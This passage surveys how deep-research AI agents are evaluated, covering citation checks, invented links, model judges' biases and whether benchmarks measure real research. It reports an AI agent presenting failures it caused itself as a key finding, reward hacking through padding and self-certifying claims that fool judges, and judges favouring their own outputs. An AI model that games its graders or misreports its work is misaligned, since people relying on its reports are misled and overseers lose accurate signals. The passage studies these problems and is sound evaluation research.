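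Low recall can come from citation mistakes as well as from made-up claims. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) traced citation errors through three open-source systems that split the work among several agents. In NVIDIA's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report came from the main agent, which writes it. About 31% of those were statements that the agent's own material didn't support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as using a well-sourced fact but dropping its citation. Telling the main agent to avoid uncited information, and giving it extracts from the sources instead of other agents' notes, raised recall by 5%.

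### DeepResearch Bench's two scores

Suppose the report for a task has U different pairs of claim and page, and the judge finds support in S of them. DeepResearch Bench calculates

citation accuracy = the average of S/U over all tasks

effective citations = the average of S over all tasks.

Accuracy is a form of precision, except that a report with no citations scores 0. These are some of the results from spring 2025:

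| System | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7% | 32.5 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |

Gemini had by far the most effective citations, but its citations were less accurate than Perplexity's. Dividing the number of effective citations by the accuracy rate suggests that a typical Gemini report had about 137 citations, 25 of which failed, while a typical Perplexity report had about 35, three of which failed. A reader who wants a wide range of sources might prefer Gemini's report, but would have many more bad citations to catch.

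Neither citation accuracy nor the number of effective citations measures recall, the share of a report's facts that have citations. An agent's accuracy doesn't fall if it leaves half its facts uncited. The number of effective citations also depends on the report's length, and an agent can raise it by citing three pages for the same fact, because the judge removes duplicates only when they cite the same page.

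### Pages the judge can't read

The judge can't check a page that the tester's software fails to open. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of commercial products, excluded about 15% of links because they led to paywalls or missing pages. Other testers may count such links as failures. Suppose a report has 100 citations, 15 of the pages won't open, and 60 of the other 85 support their claims. The report's precision is 71% if the tester excludes the 15 unopened pages and 60% if the tester counts them as failures.

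A page that blocks the tester's software may open normally for a person. Rao and colleagues rechecked links that had returned a "forbidden" error and found that 99.7% of them were live. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs its judge not to count a failed download as evidence against a claim, and lets it answer that there is too little material to decide.

A news site may also update an article after the agent reads it, so a citation that was right in April may fail a check in June. Testers who control the harness can avoid this by saving each page when the agent opens it, but they usually can't do that with a commercial product.

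Testers often shorten long pages to save money, which causes a different problem. Onweller and colleagues' judge is given only the first 5,000 characters of a page to assess its relevance. That is usually enough to identify the topic, but a judge with the same limit would miss a robot sales figure on page 40 of a government report.

### Unsupported claims in research products

The *DeepTRACE* team put 303 questions to nine search and research products in August 2025. They counted a statement as unsupported if none of the sources the product listed supported it, even sources that the answer cited elsewhere. This is more lenient than citation recall, but most of the research agents still did badly:

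| Product | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | One-sided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 80.1% |
| You.com deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% |

The figures for Perplexity are hard to reconcile. Its answers had about seven relevant statements each, so if 97.5% of those were unsupported, there would be only one supported relevant statement in every six answers. Its citation accuracy could then be 58% only if nearly all its accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. Du and colleagues measured Perplexity's accuracy at 90% a few months earlier, with different questions and a different judge. The gap between GPT-5 and the others is probably real, but the exact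 rates are uncertain.

The last column covers 168 questions on debated subjects. The team called an answer one-sided unless it included points both for and against. Many of the questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", lean one way, so some one-sided answers do what the user asked. The measure also describes only the answers, and a one-sided answer could still have varied sources.

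Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, provide better evidence about the range of sources. They studied 171,264 conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, mostly ordinary chats rather than deep research. Ten websites supplied 21.3% of ChatGPT's search results and 32.3% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube dominated both but never appeared in Claude's results. People who ask different products the same question can therefore get answers based on quite different parts of the web. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok also used sources without crediting them. Between 14% and 53% of their claims matched a search result that the answer didn't cite.

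Other studies count citation errors instead of calculating rates. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) used a judge with web access to sort citation errors into three types. On market analysis tasks, GPT-5 averaged 65 errors per report: 44 unsupported claims, 11 dead links and 10 irrelevant pages. Open Deep Research, an open-source system, averaged 92. These counts make long reports look worse. They also penalise an agent for combining sources to support a claim, because each source that doesn't support the claim on its own counts as an error.

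### Dead links and invented links

Rao and colleagues tested about 23,000 links from reports that ten systems had written for DeepResearch Bench. If a link didn't work, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classified broken links with an archived copy as out of date and the other broken links as invented.

| System | Links | Not working | Apparently invented |
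|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Eight simpler search models | 7,839 | 6.8% | 4.8% |

Only Gemini's agent invents links more often than simpler models, although the paper concludes that deep research agents do so in general. The archive is also incomplete, so some links counted as invented may have led to real pages. Amani and colleagues found a rate of only 1% to 2% in ordinary chats.

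Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking their own links, the share that were dead fell below 1% for each model.

A working link is weak evidence that the page supports the claim, however. Onweller and colleagues ran 14 models in their own harness on 130 research questions. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The share of supported claims fell with more searching, from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 as the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150. The team suspects that models confuse facts from different pages after reading many of them.

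A report can also overstate what is in a real, relevant source. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examined cases where a model described a paper as closely matching a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 such descriptions, although the small sample makes the true rate very uncertain.

### Supported, true and trustworthy

A citation check shows whether a source supports a claim. It doesn't show whether the claim is true or whether the source deserves trust. Suppose Saudi Arabia really has 60 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers (an invented figure):

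| What the report does | Source supports claim | Claim is true | Source deserves trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a robot dealer's inflated figure of 90 | Yes | No | No |
| Repeats an official figure of 75, since corrected to 60 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gives 60, citing an official page about wages | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives 60, citing an anonymous forum post | Yes | Yes | No |

A report made up of claims like the first would get a perfect score for citation accuracy. The third claim would lose marks even though its figure is correct.

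*DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that DeepResearch Bench's citation score doesn't measure whether claims are true. The team used 15 pairs of claims, each with a true claim and a plausible false one, both with citations that supported them. The score stayed the same as the team replaced more of the true claims with false ones. It had little room to change, because the test was designed so that every citation matched its claim.

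*DREAM* scores the three properties separately:

- **Factuality:** The evaluator ignores the report's citations. It turns each claim into a neutral search query, looks for outside evidence, and judges the claim against what it finds. In the test with false claims, this score fell as their number rose.
- **Citation integrity:** This combines the share of checkable claims that have a citation with the share of cited claims that their source supports, using the same formula as F1. An agent that cites a tenth of its claims, all correctly, scores only 18%.
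- **Domain authoritativeness:** The evaluator rates the reputation of the websites that the report cites.

The team tested three open-source agents on three sets of research tasks:

| Agent | Factuality | Citation integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Smolagents Open Deep Research | 58.2 | 4.8 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 55.1 | 1.0 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 44.6 | 15.9 |

The agent with the best citations had the lowest factuality score, so the agent a tester recommended would have depended on which of the two they measured.

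### The limits of outside evidence

Checking facts beyond the cited page takes more work, and the evaluator can make the same mistakes as the agent. If many websites repeat the dealer's figure of 90, a search may appear to confirm it. The checker in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) searches for other sources that support a document's main claim and labels the document misleading if it finds none. This kind of check could also reject a correct new result that only one team has published.

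Outside evidence can also lead an evaluator to miss a bad citation. If the evaluator finds a good source for the figure of 60, it may overlook that the report cited a page about wages. *CompareDR* prevents this by asking the judge for two verdicts, one based only on the cited pages and the other on all the evidence, and by forbidding the use of extra sources to support the first.

*DeepFact* has one agent audit another's verdicts. Each agent first checks a claim independently, then compares its verdict with the other's and makes a final decision. The final verdicts were more accurate than the audited agent's alone, even when a weaker agent audited a stronger one. But the auditor relies on evidence the two agents have already found, so it can't correct an error if both missed the source that reveals it.

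## How reliable are model judges of research reports?

Testers usually check a model judge by having people grade some of the same reports and measuring how often the judge agrees with the human graders. For research reports, published agreement figures range from about 50% to 100%, largely because studies define agreement differently.

### What counts as agreement

For DeepResearch Bench, Du and colleagues recruited more than 70 people with master's degrees. On each of 50 tasks, three of them scored four agents' reports without seeing the model judge's scores. The judge preferred the same report as the experts in 71.3% of pairs.

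For ResearchRubrics, nine people checked 303 reports criterion by criterion. Sharma and colleagues used macro F1 to measure how well three model judges agreed with them. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each possible verdict, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. The judges scored between 0.72 and 0.76 when the only verdicts were "met" and "not met". Sharma and colleagues put the gap between the judges and the best human agreement at 12 to 17 points.

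Wang and colleagues report much higher figures for LiveResearchBench:

| What the judges assessed | Agreement | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | An expert sided with at least one of two judges |
| Presentation | 98.3% | The same |
| Depth of analysis | 92.5% | The same, on 40 comparisons where the candidate judges disagreed |
| Missing citations | 85.9% | People confirmed the problems that the judges flagged |
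| Contradictions | 82% | The same |

In the first three rows, the expert read the judges' explanations before choosing between them, and a well-written explanation can be persuasive. It is also easy for the expert to agree with at least one judge, because on a yes-or-no checklist, one of them must match the expert whenever the two disagree. This guaranteed agreement on the 16% of presentation items where the judges disagreed. The last two rows show how many of the flagged problems were real, but not how many problems the judges missed.

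In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five people read a judge's scores and reasoning for 254 criteria on DeepResearch Bench tasks and marked 97.5% of the judgments as reasonable. This is a much weaker test than asking people to grade the reports themselves, because a reader may find several different scores reasonable.

### How often experts agree

Experts who compare reports without seeing the judge's verdict often disagree with one another. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) studied this with ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of real computer science questions. Five experts ranked reports from six systems, three at a time, which gave 600 pairs. The paper also includes figures from other benchmarks, including OpenScholar and ResearchQA. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports a small study in which 50 people with graduate training compared ten pairs of AI-written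 research reports.

| Benchmark or study | Judge and expert agree | Two experts agree |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 75% | 84% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | 68% | 58% |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| OpenScholar | 50% | 68% |

In two of these studies, the judge agreed with experts more often than the experts agreed with one another. The judge may simply be close to the majority view, so this doesn't show that it judges better than an expert. Suppose each expert independently picks the more popular of two reports 70% of the time. Two experts will then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a judge that always picks the more popular report will agree with an expert 70% of the time.

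The low figures for ScholarQA-CS2 are partly due to ties. The team counted a disagreement whenever one expert called a pair equal and another had a preference. They report that giving half credit for these cases would raise expert agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%, but it could raise agreement to 77.5% at most, so one of the two reported figures must be wrong. Agreement also rose when the team compared only three systems of clearly different quality.

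Some of the disagreement is about what makes a report good. One expert's preferences followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another cared much more about whether citations supported the claims, so a single score can't match both.

Hwang and colleagues also conclude that judges resemble people who know the general area more than people who know the exact topic. The judge agreed with experts on 65.0% of pairs when the questions were near the experts' field, and on 57.3% when the experts had written the questions themselves. The samples were only 60 and 75 pairs, respectively, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

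### How averages hide errors

A judge can rank agents well and still be unreliable on single reports. On DeepResearch Bench, a judge that was simply prompted for a score agreed with experts on only 58.9% of pairs of reports. Yet the agents' average scores under that prompt correlated with the experts' averages at 0.989, almost as high as the 0.995 for the full method.

Suppose, for example, that agent A's reports are always 5 points better than agent B's, and the judge's score for any report is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 15 points. The error in the difference between two reports' scores then has a standard deviation of about 21 points, and the judge will pick A's report only 59% of the time. Over 100 tasks the errors mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of the average difference falls to about 2.1 points and the judge will rank A first 99% of the time.

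The correlation on DeepResearch Bench covers only four agents, two of which were clearly better than the others, so most methods would rank them roughly correctly. Within single tasks, the correlation was about 0.60, even after the team dropped 13 of the 50 tasks because the experts' scores were too inconsistent.

On ScholarQA-CS2, the rank correlation between the judge and the experts was 0.40 for whole systems and 0.25 for single reports. The correlation for systems rose to 0.70 without Elicit, a research product whose reports the experts liked less than the judge did. The researchers suspect that their own reformatting of Elicit's reports put the experts off.

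Averaging scores across reports helps only with errors that vary from report to report. If a judge always gives one agent 5 extra points, testing on more tasks will make the wrong ranking look more certain.

### Planting known flaws

Experts' preferences can't show which errors a judge misses, so *Time to REFLECT* (May 2026) tests judges on cases where the right verdict is known, a method called meta-evaluation. Its benchmark, REFLECT, has 472 pairs, each containing a real agent run or report and a copy with one planted flaw.

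A language model made the edits, following a list of 17 types of flaw. In 140 pairs the flaw is in the agent's reasoning, such as repeating a failed search. In 132 it is in the use of tools, such as dropping one of the user's conditions from a query. In the other 200 it is in the final report. One edited report swaps its two recommendations, so each is given for the wrong situation. Another replaces selenate, a compound used in fertiliser, with selenite.

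Two people with graduate-level training checked that the edited version contained the flaw, that the original did not, and that the edit had caused no other major problem. Their agreement was high (kappa 0.86). Any other errors in the original also appear in the edited version.

Fourteen judges scored the two versions separately. A judge succeeded if it gave the original a strictly higher score:

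| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

The best results in the three columns are also the best of all 14 judges. The paper concludes that current judges are unreliable.

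### Are the judges worse than a coin toss?

The 47.5% score can't be compared with the 50% expected from guessing, because a tie counts as a failure, and ties are likely when a judge marks a long report from 1 to 5 on a few dimensions. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored zero on 140 reasoning pairs. If it had given the two versions in each pair different scores at random, it would have been right about 70 times, so it must have given them the same score almost every time.

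If a judge ties on a share t of pairs and is right on a share r of the rest, its accuracy is (1 − t)r. Two very different judges could therefore both score 47.5%:

| Pairs tied | Right when not tied | Accuracy | Accuracy with half credit for ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| 5% | 50% | 47.5% | 50.0% |

The first judge misses many flaws but is nearly always right when it doesn't declare a tie, while the second picks at random. The paper doesn't report tie rates, so we can't tell which of the two the real judges resemble.

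Some ties are also reasonable, because few graders would lower a report's score for planted flaws as small as changing "admits" to "admit" or swapping two citation numbers. But flaws in language make up only 30 of the 200 report pairs, and leaving them out would raise GPT-5.3-Codex's score only from 47.5% to 48.2%. The best judge succeeded on 51.8% of the 83 pairs with invented facts, bad citations or missing evidence.

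REFLECT therefore shows that an overall score is a poor way to detect single errors, including serious ones, but not that judges prefer flawed reports. A high score for the report on Saudi robots would be weak evidence that its figures are right.

### Judging in smaller parts

The same judges did better when they scored one step of a run, or one part of a report, at a time:

| Judge | Whole run | One step | Whole report | One part |
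|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |

The largest gain, for Qwen3-32B without a rubric, was 34.3 points. A flaw is a bigger share of a short passage than of a whole report, so it is more likely to change the score. But a tester who doesn't know where the flaw is has to grade every part. Judges that read the whole text were also better at noticing some problems, such as a report that drifts off topic.

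Rubrics raised accuracy on reports for all four judges, by up to 33.7 points. Part of this gain may come from rarer ties, because a rubric score averages several marks and so can take more values than the single whole number from 1 to 10 that a judge gives without a rubric. On agents' runs, rubrics had mixed effects and sometimes made weaker judges worse.

The most accurate setups showed the judge the original and a flawed version side by side, in both orders, and asked it to reason before deciding. They were also among the most expensive. Accuracy fell, especially for agents' runs, when the judge had to pick the original from among four to seven flawed versions. Some drop is unavoidable, because the judge must prefer the original to every flawed version instead of just one. The drop still matters to developers who generate several reports and keep the one with the highest score.

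### Length, polish and order

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on 1,944 expert-labelled cases, including 840 research reports. One report was supposed to explain how to simulate an electric field when a molecule's orientation is uncertain. It was about 12,000 tokens long but had only a few sentences on the uncertainty, which was the point of the question. The judge Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while people gave it 5.87. In another case, the judge confused two technologies with similar names and gave 8.85 to a report that people scored at 5.37.

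These are single cases, chosen to illustrate failures. They suggest that a long, well-organised report can hide a missing answer, but they don't show how often this happens. When the team sorted cases by length, judges were less accurate on longer texts in some sets but not in others. This measures how hard long texts are to judge, not whether judges prefer them. None of these studies isolates the effect of a confident tone on judges of research reports, so any claim about its size would be a guess.

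The effect of order is easier to measure. Testers show the judge two texts, show them again in reverse order, and count how often it picks the same position both times. A judge choosing at random would do so on half the pairs.

| Judge | Creative writing | Medical reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |

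The medical reviews are closer to research reports, and on those GPT-5.2 contradicted itself about as often as if it had chosen at random. Order seems to matter much less on DeepResearch Bench, where the judge scores an agent's report against a reference on detailed criteria. Swapping the two lowered agreement with experts by less than two points.

### A judge's own family

Models also tend to favour their own writing, although the best measurements come from outside deep research. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text follows a formatting rule. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if it was their own. This increase is relative, so an error rate of 20% would rise to over 30%. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations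 with more subjective criteria, the bias moved scores by up to 10 points.

A model may rank its own answer highly because the answer is better, not because the model is biased. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) controls for this by comparing how a judge ranks its own answer with how other judges rank it. In its test on medical questions, every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so judges seem to favour a familiar writing style even when the answers are unlabelled.

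The model that writes a benchmark's tasks and criteria may introduce a similar bias. Huang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to build DRBench Pro, and Claude Opus 5 came first on it. They then rebuilt ten cases with Kimi K2.6 and kept the same judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Agent | Built by Claude | Built by Kimi |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.8% | 40.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 51.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.7% | 34.2% |
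| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 44.1% | 25.8% |

Claude stayed first, but its lead over Grok fell from 5.6 points to 2.6. This is suggestive at most, because there were only ten cases and Claude's lead over Sonar grew slightly.

### Repeatability and partial credit

Model judges are much better at repeating their own verdicts than at matching people's. *DeepSurvey* (2026) had a judge grade AI-written literature surveys several times. In one setup, the standard deviation of the scores was only 0.244% of their average, though a judge with a consistent bias would be just as repeatable. The judge's agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.646, close to the 0.696 between people.

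Repeatability is also high for single criteria. *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on software specifications, collected nine model verdicts on each of 39,698 decisions. All nine agreed on 85.8% of them.

Judges agree with people less when they can award partial credit. These are macro F1 scores:

| Benchmark and judge | Two verdicts | Three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics, three judges | 0.72–0.76 | 0.53–0.57 |
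| DRBench Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| DRBench Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 | 0.630 |
| DRBench Pro, Qwen3.8 Max | 0.840 | 0.718 |

Both teams conclude that grading is more reliable with two verdicts than with three. The comparison slightly favors two verdicts, because random guessing would score about 0.50 with two and 0.33 with three if all verdicts were equally common. That accounts for much of the drop of nearly 20 points on ResearchRubrics, but probably not all of it. Two verdicts also lose detail, since a report that gives four of five required facts gets the same mark as one that gives none. Splitting the criterion into five, one for each fact, would keep the detail while still using two verdicts.

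The formula that turns verdicts into a score also matters. Huang and colleagues applied several formulas to the same verdicts on 72 reports. The simple share of criteria met had a rank correlation of 0.60 with experts' overall ratings. Their own formula, which rewards a report for following connected facts in depth as well as covering the main topics, reached 0.83.

### Training an agent against a judge

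Developers also use judges to train agents, by rewarding reports that score well. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the danger with a simple model:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

An agent can learn to exploit a judge's bias because it is predictable, but it can't learn to exploit noise, which differs from report to report. Suppose a judge adds 2 points for every extra 1,000 words. An agent could gain 10 points by finding better evidence or by adding 5,000 words of padding. Either would raise the average score, but padding is easier to learn. The paper's list of likely biases includes wordiness, flattery and "self-certification", where a text contains assurances of its own quality.

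*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier study in which trained models added long evaluations of their own answers, which fooled the model checking the rubric. An agent might similarly end a report on Saudi robots by claiming to have verified every figure and met every requirement.

An incomplete rubric can reward a flawed answer even if the judge applies it perfectly. In an example from *RubricArmor* (2026), a model-written rubric checked only whether an answer named the right capital, so an answer that did so but contained another factual error earned full reward. Training an agent with such a rubric does not penalize the faults it leaves out.

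Most of this evidence comes from general rubric-based training, so it is unclear how large the problem is for research agents. It still limits what the agreement studies can establish, because a judge whose scores agreed with people's on ordinary reports may do worse on reports from an agent trained extensively to score well with that judge. Testers can reduce the risk by grading with a different judge from the one used in training and by having people read some of the highest-scoring reports.

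### What improves a judge

Model judges become more reliable mainly when they are asked narrower questions. Wang and colleagues found that judges agreed with people less than 60% of the time when they gave a single score from 0 to 10. Once a judge had rated a report as good overall, it rarely checked for errors, so the team switched to checklists and lists of specific mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that a rubric raised the average judge's accuracy from 55% to 71% on DeepResearch Bench reports. On a newer set of 640 reports, which kept their original tables and layout, accuracy rose only from 42% to 48%. Rubrics lowered accuracy on the medical reviews. The short examples in ResearchRubrics' criteria raised agreement by only one to four points.

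Judging two reports in both orders and averaging the results removes a consistent preference for one position, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling which report is stronger. If the judge picks whichever report comes first both times, the result is a tie, which is less misleading than a winner chosen by position.

Using several judges helps a little. In *SLR-Eval*, the majority of nine verdicts agreed with one human reviewer 92.4% of the time and with another 89.7%, compared with 91.3% and 88.5% for a single verdict. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel reduced self-preference without removing it. But more judges aren't always better. Wang and colleagues left Claude 4 Sonnet out of their panel because it often disagreed with the experts.

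Human audits are the only one of these remedies that can reveal an error all the judges share. The auditors need to answer the same question as the judge without seeing its verdict. When Hwang and colleagues compared a judge's coverage scores with experts' overall preferences, they agreed on 25% of pairs. Agreement rose to about 60% when the experts rated coverage itself. For citations, it reached 69% to 75% once the experts and the judge checked the same claims.

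An audit needs only about 250 independent verdicts to measure agreement to within five percentage points, if the true agreement is about 80%. Verdicts on the same report aren't fully independent, so checking a few criteria on many reports is better than checking every criterion on a few reports.

The results can then correct the scores. Rearranging the earlier formula for judge errors, where n is the rate of wrong fails and f the rate of wrong passes, gives

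true pass rate = (observed pass rate − f)/(1 − n − f).

Suppose two agents both have an observed pass rate of 70%, and the judge wrongly fails 5% of each agent's acceptable reports (n = 5%). The judge also wrongly passes 20% of the first agent's failures but 30% of the second's, because the second agent belongs to the judge's own model family. The corrected pass rates are 66.7% and 61.5%. An audit that pooled the two agents would miss this difference, so testers need to estimate the error rates separately for each agent.

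## Do high scores mean good research?

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability people take it to measure. For example, a driving theory exam may be fair and consistently marked, but a high score doesn't show that someone can steer. Better marking wouldn't change this, because the exam doesn't test steering.

A test can mismeasure research ability in two ways. Its scores may depend on something else, such as memorized answers, a token limit or a judge model's bias toward its own model family. It may also leave out part of the ability, which is harder to notice because an untested skill doesn't affect the score.

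### What the tests leave out

| Part of research | Short-answer benchmarks | Report benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | No | No |
| Finding evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Weighing conflicting sources | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Knowing when to stop | Mainly in list questions | Rarely |
| Drawing a sound conclusion | Only if it is a single fact | Partly |
| Admitting gaps | Rarely | Rarely |
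| Adding something new | No | Rarely |

In both kinds of test, someone other than the agent chooses the question. *DRACO* also specifies much of what a researcher would have to work out next, such as where to look and which comparison would be useful. Perplexity's users got better results when they gave more context, so the team added context to the tasks. They turned a request to use proxy statements (company filings that cover executive pay) into an instruction to fetch the latest one from the US regulator's website. They also turned a request about executive pay at Google into a comparison of Google, Meta and Apple.

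Choosing a question may be harder for models than planning a study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the scientist's published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions. A leading scientist is a demanding standard, and the comparison covers one scholar in one field. Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses that put AI's taste in experiments above an expert baseline.

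Conflicting evidence is scarce in these tests partly because it makes grading difficult. DRACO's filter kept only tasks on which several experts would agree about what makes a good answer. This makes the scores fairer, but it also tends to remove subjects on which experts disagree because the evidence conflicts. Short-answer questions need one defensible answer, so their writers have a similar reason to avoid such subjects.

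Rubrics also give agents little reason to admit that they couldn't find something, even though a made-up figure is much worse for the reader than a missing one. An average DRACO task has 20.1 factual criteria that reward a correct statement and 0.4 that penalise a wrong one. If an agent can't find the number of robots in Saudi factories, a guess will usually score no worse than leaving the figure out, and might earn the points. The guess may lose points if the rubric has a criterion about unsupported claims.

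New findings are also difficult to reward. The writer of a short-answer question must already know the answer, and an original insight can earn credit under a rubric only if the rubric's writer anticipated it or wrote a criterion general enough to include it.

### Do the two kinds of test agree?

If finding facts and writing reports drew on the same skill, agents would rank in roughly the same order on both kinds of test. Three systems appear in the results of both DeepSearchQA, which mostly asks for lists, and DRACO:

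| System | DeepSearchQA (F1) | DRACO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 81.9% | 59.0% |
| o3 Deep Research | 66.5% | 52.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40.2% | 46.7% |

The order is the same, but three systems would fall in the same order by chance one time in six. This match also depends on DRACO's judge, since another judge ranked Claude Opus 4.5 above the o3 agent.

Models with similar scores on one kind of test can also differ clearly on the other. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were less than half a point apart on BrowseComp, but Claude led by 6 to 10 points on DRBench Pro, depending on which model had built the cases.

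Some of this is arithmetic. The correlation between two tests shrinks when the systems are close together in ability. Suppose the correlation is r across a wide range of agents, and the leading agents' scores on the first test have only a fraction u of the full spread. If the relationship between the tests is otherwise the same, the correlation among the leaders is

r′ = ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²).

If the correlation across all agents (r) is 0.9 and the leaders' scores have a fifth of the full spread, the correlation among the leaders (r′) is only 0.38. Both tests could therefore be good for telling a 2026 agent from a 2025 one, yet rank different agents first among this month's.

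### Epoch AI's own work as a test

Researchers can also check a benchmark by comparing its scores with the verdicts of people who need the work done. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, did this with its own staff's tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

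*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores models' work by the share of an employee's requirements that it met. Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if the work scored 100%. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at about 65%. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do.

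Epoch tested newer models in November and again graded the work by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

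The two leading models were about level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, but they were 17 points apart on the work:

| Model | Round | Index | Epoch's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | About 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | About 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | About the same as Fable 5.2 | 65% |

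The index score for Fable 5.2 comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* for November. If the two rounds were equally hard, OpenAI's newer model improved only on the benchmarks, while Anthropic's improved on both the benchmarks and this work.

A 17-point gap on only 11 tasks is less certain than it looks. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error for the average difference would be about 17 points. Another test of expert work, reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), put the models in a different order, with GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. Neither result settles which model is better at professional work in general.

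No model met the standard, but Epoch had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing tasks that models can already do makes it more likely that they will fail all the rest. The work also differs from web research, especially the graphic design and the data tools, and the index doesn't specifically measure search. The results are a warning about benchmark averages in general, and only indirect evidence about BrowseComp or DRACO.

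### Unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set agents a much harder task than writing a report. They gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet public, and asked the original authors to review the agents' attempts. One question was about the structure of language models' personas and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model built to analyse tables receives data unlike the data it is meant to handle.

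Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of model use, time on specialised chips and full access to the web. It completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The authors were impressed by its literature reviews and noted that its early hypotheses resembled their own. But they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

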